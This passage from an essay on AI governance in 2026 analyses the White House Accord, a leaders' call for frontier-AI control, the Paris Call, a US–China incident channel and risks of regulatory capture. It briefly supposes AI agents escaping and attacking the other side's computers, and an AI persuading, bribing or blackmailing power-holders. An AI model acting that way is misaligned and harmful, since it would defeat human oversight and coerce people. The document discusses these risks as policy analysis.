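President Trump told the United Nations in September that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". His administration's measures are voluntary. An executive order in June set up a process for developers to show the government their models before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

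The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the accord. Each company promises four controls: monitoring of its models during training and deployment, an internal team that confirms the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that receives the reports. The signatories say it "may make sense" to make these steps law as the technology develops.

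The Accord requires no proof and doesn't make anyone stop or slow down. An auditor could find that all of a company's controls work as intended while its models improve themselves at full speed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord names no common auditor or single testing method, so a clean report from one company may not mean the same as one from another. Nvidia signed the Accord, and its chips would be an obvious place for the locks that Tegmark and Omohundro want, but none of the four layers concerns hardware.

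Still, outside audits could be a first step towards enforcing stronger rules. An auditor who already has access to the training records could check, with little extra work, that a developer had observed a waiting period.

### Calls, and a channel to Beijing

On 21 September, 22 political leaders published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. Verification here means checking that people follow the rules, not formal proof.

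The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* observes that the leaders don't explicitly ask for a slowdown. Their call isn't binding, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) adds that it creates no agency and sets no thresholds. Neither the United States nor China signed it. Convening states may also be too slow. If a generation takes a week and a meeting takes a month to arrange, the model under discussion will be several generations old by the time the states meet.

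Aguirre responded for his institute in *Statement* (2026), which welcomes the calls for pacing and coordination but says the urgency "requires practical solutions". A November meeting initiated by President Macron went a little further. In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), policymakers, researchers and developers commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the developers also promise to disclose known risks and plan ways to interrupt their models, and that seven companies took part, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The French announcement gives no timetable or penalties.

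The talks between the United States and China matter more for the race because those are the only two countries in Amodei's estimate. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reports that on 20 September officials discussed a channel for AI concerns. After the two presidents met later that week, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November.

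Neither country has to prove anything, slow down or stop as a result, so inspectors have nothing to check yet. A channel for incidents could still help. If one side's agents escape and attack the other's computers, a quick explanation might prevent a dangerous misreading. The channel could also help the two sides learn what evidence each would accept, which they would need to know before agreeing to even a 60-day wait.

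### Who checks the regulator

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, criticizes Amodei's second essay. According to Freedom Bunker, he complains that rules aimed at companies with large legal teams let those companies write the rules and then shut everyone else out. Amodei acknowledges in his first essay that supporting regulation has brought accusations of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its own regulator.

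Some rules entrench incumbents more than others. A waiting period delays every company by the same number of days, but a proof takes a fixed amount of work, which is much harder on a small company. Eleven person-years is little more than a day's work for each employee of a company with 2,000 people, but more than six months' work for everyone at a company with 20. Public tools and shared libraries of proofs would narrow that gap. A regulator could also exempt developers far behind the frontier, although they would lose the exemption just as they became serious competitors.

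Le Pogam also objects in Freedom Bunker that the essay discusses at length how to control AI but never how to control the officials who could shut it down. An official can't quietly favour a friend when a proof is checked, because the checker applies fixed rules and anyone can rerun it, whereas judging a safety case leaves plenty of room for favouritism. But somebody still writes the specification and decides which systems need a proof, so a company that can influence those decisions could still get favourable treatment.

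Tegmark and Omohundro also warn that no amount of technical work will be enough if the first company to build superintelligence can capture its national government, and that an AI might persuade, bribe or blackmail small groups of people who hold too much power. An agency that was the only issuer of tokens would be such a group. A meta-contract could spread that power, for example by requiring five of seven independent bodies to sign before tokens are issued. An attacker would have to corrupt five bodies to start a forbidden project, but only three to shut down every permitted project.
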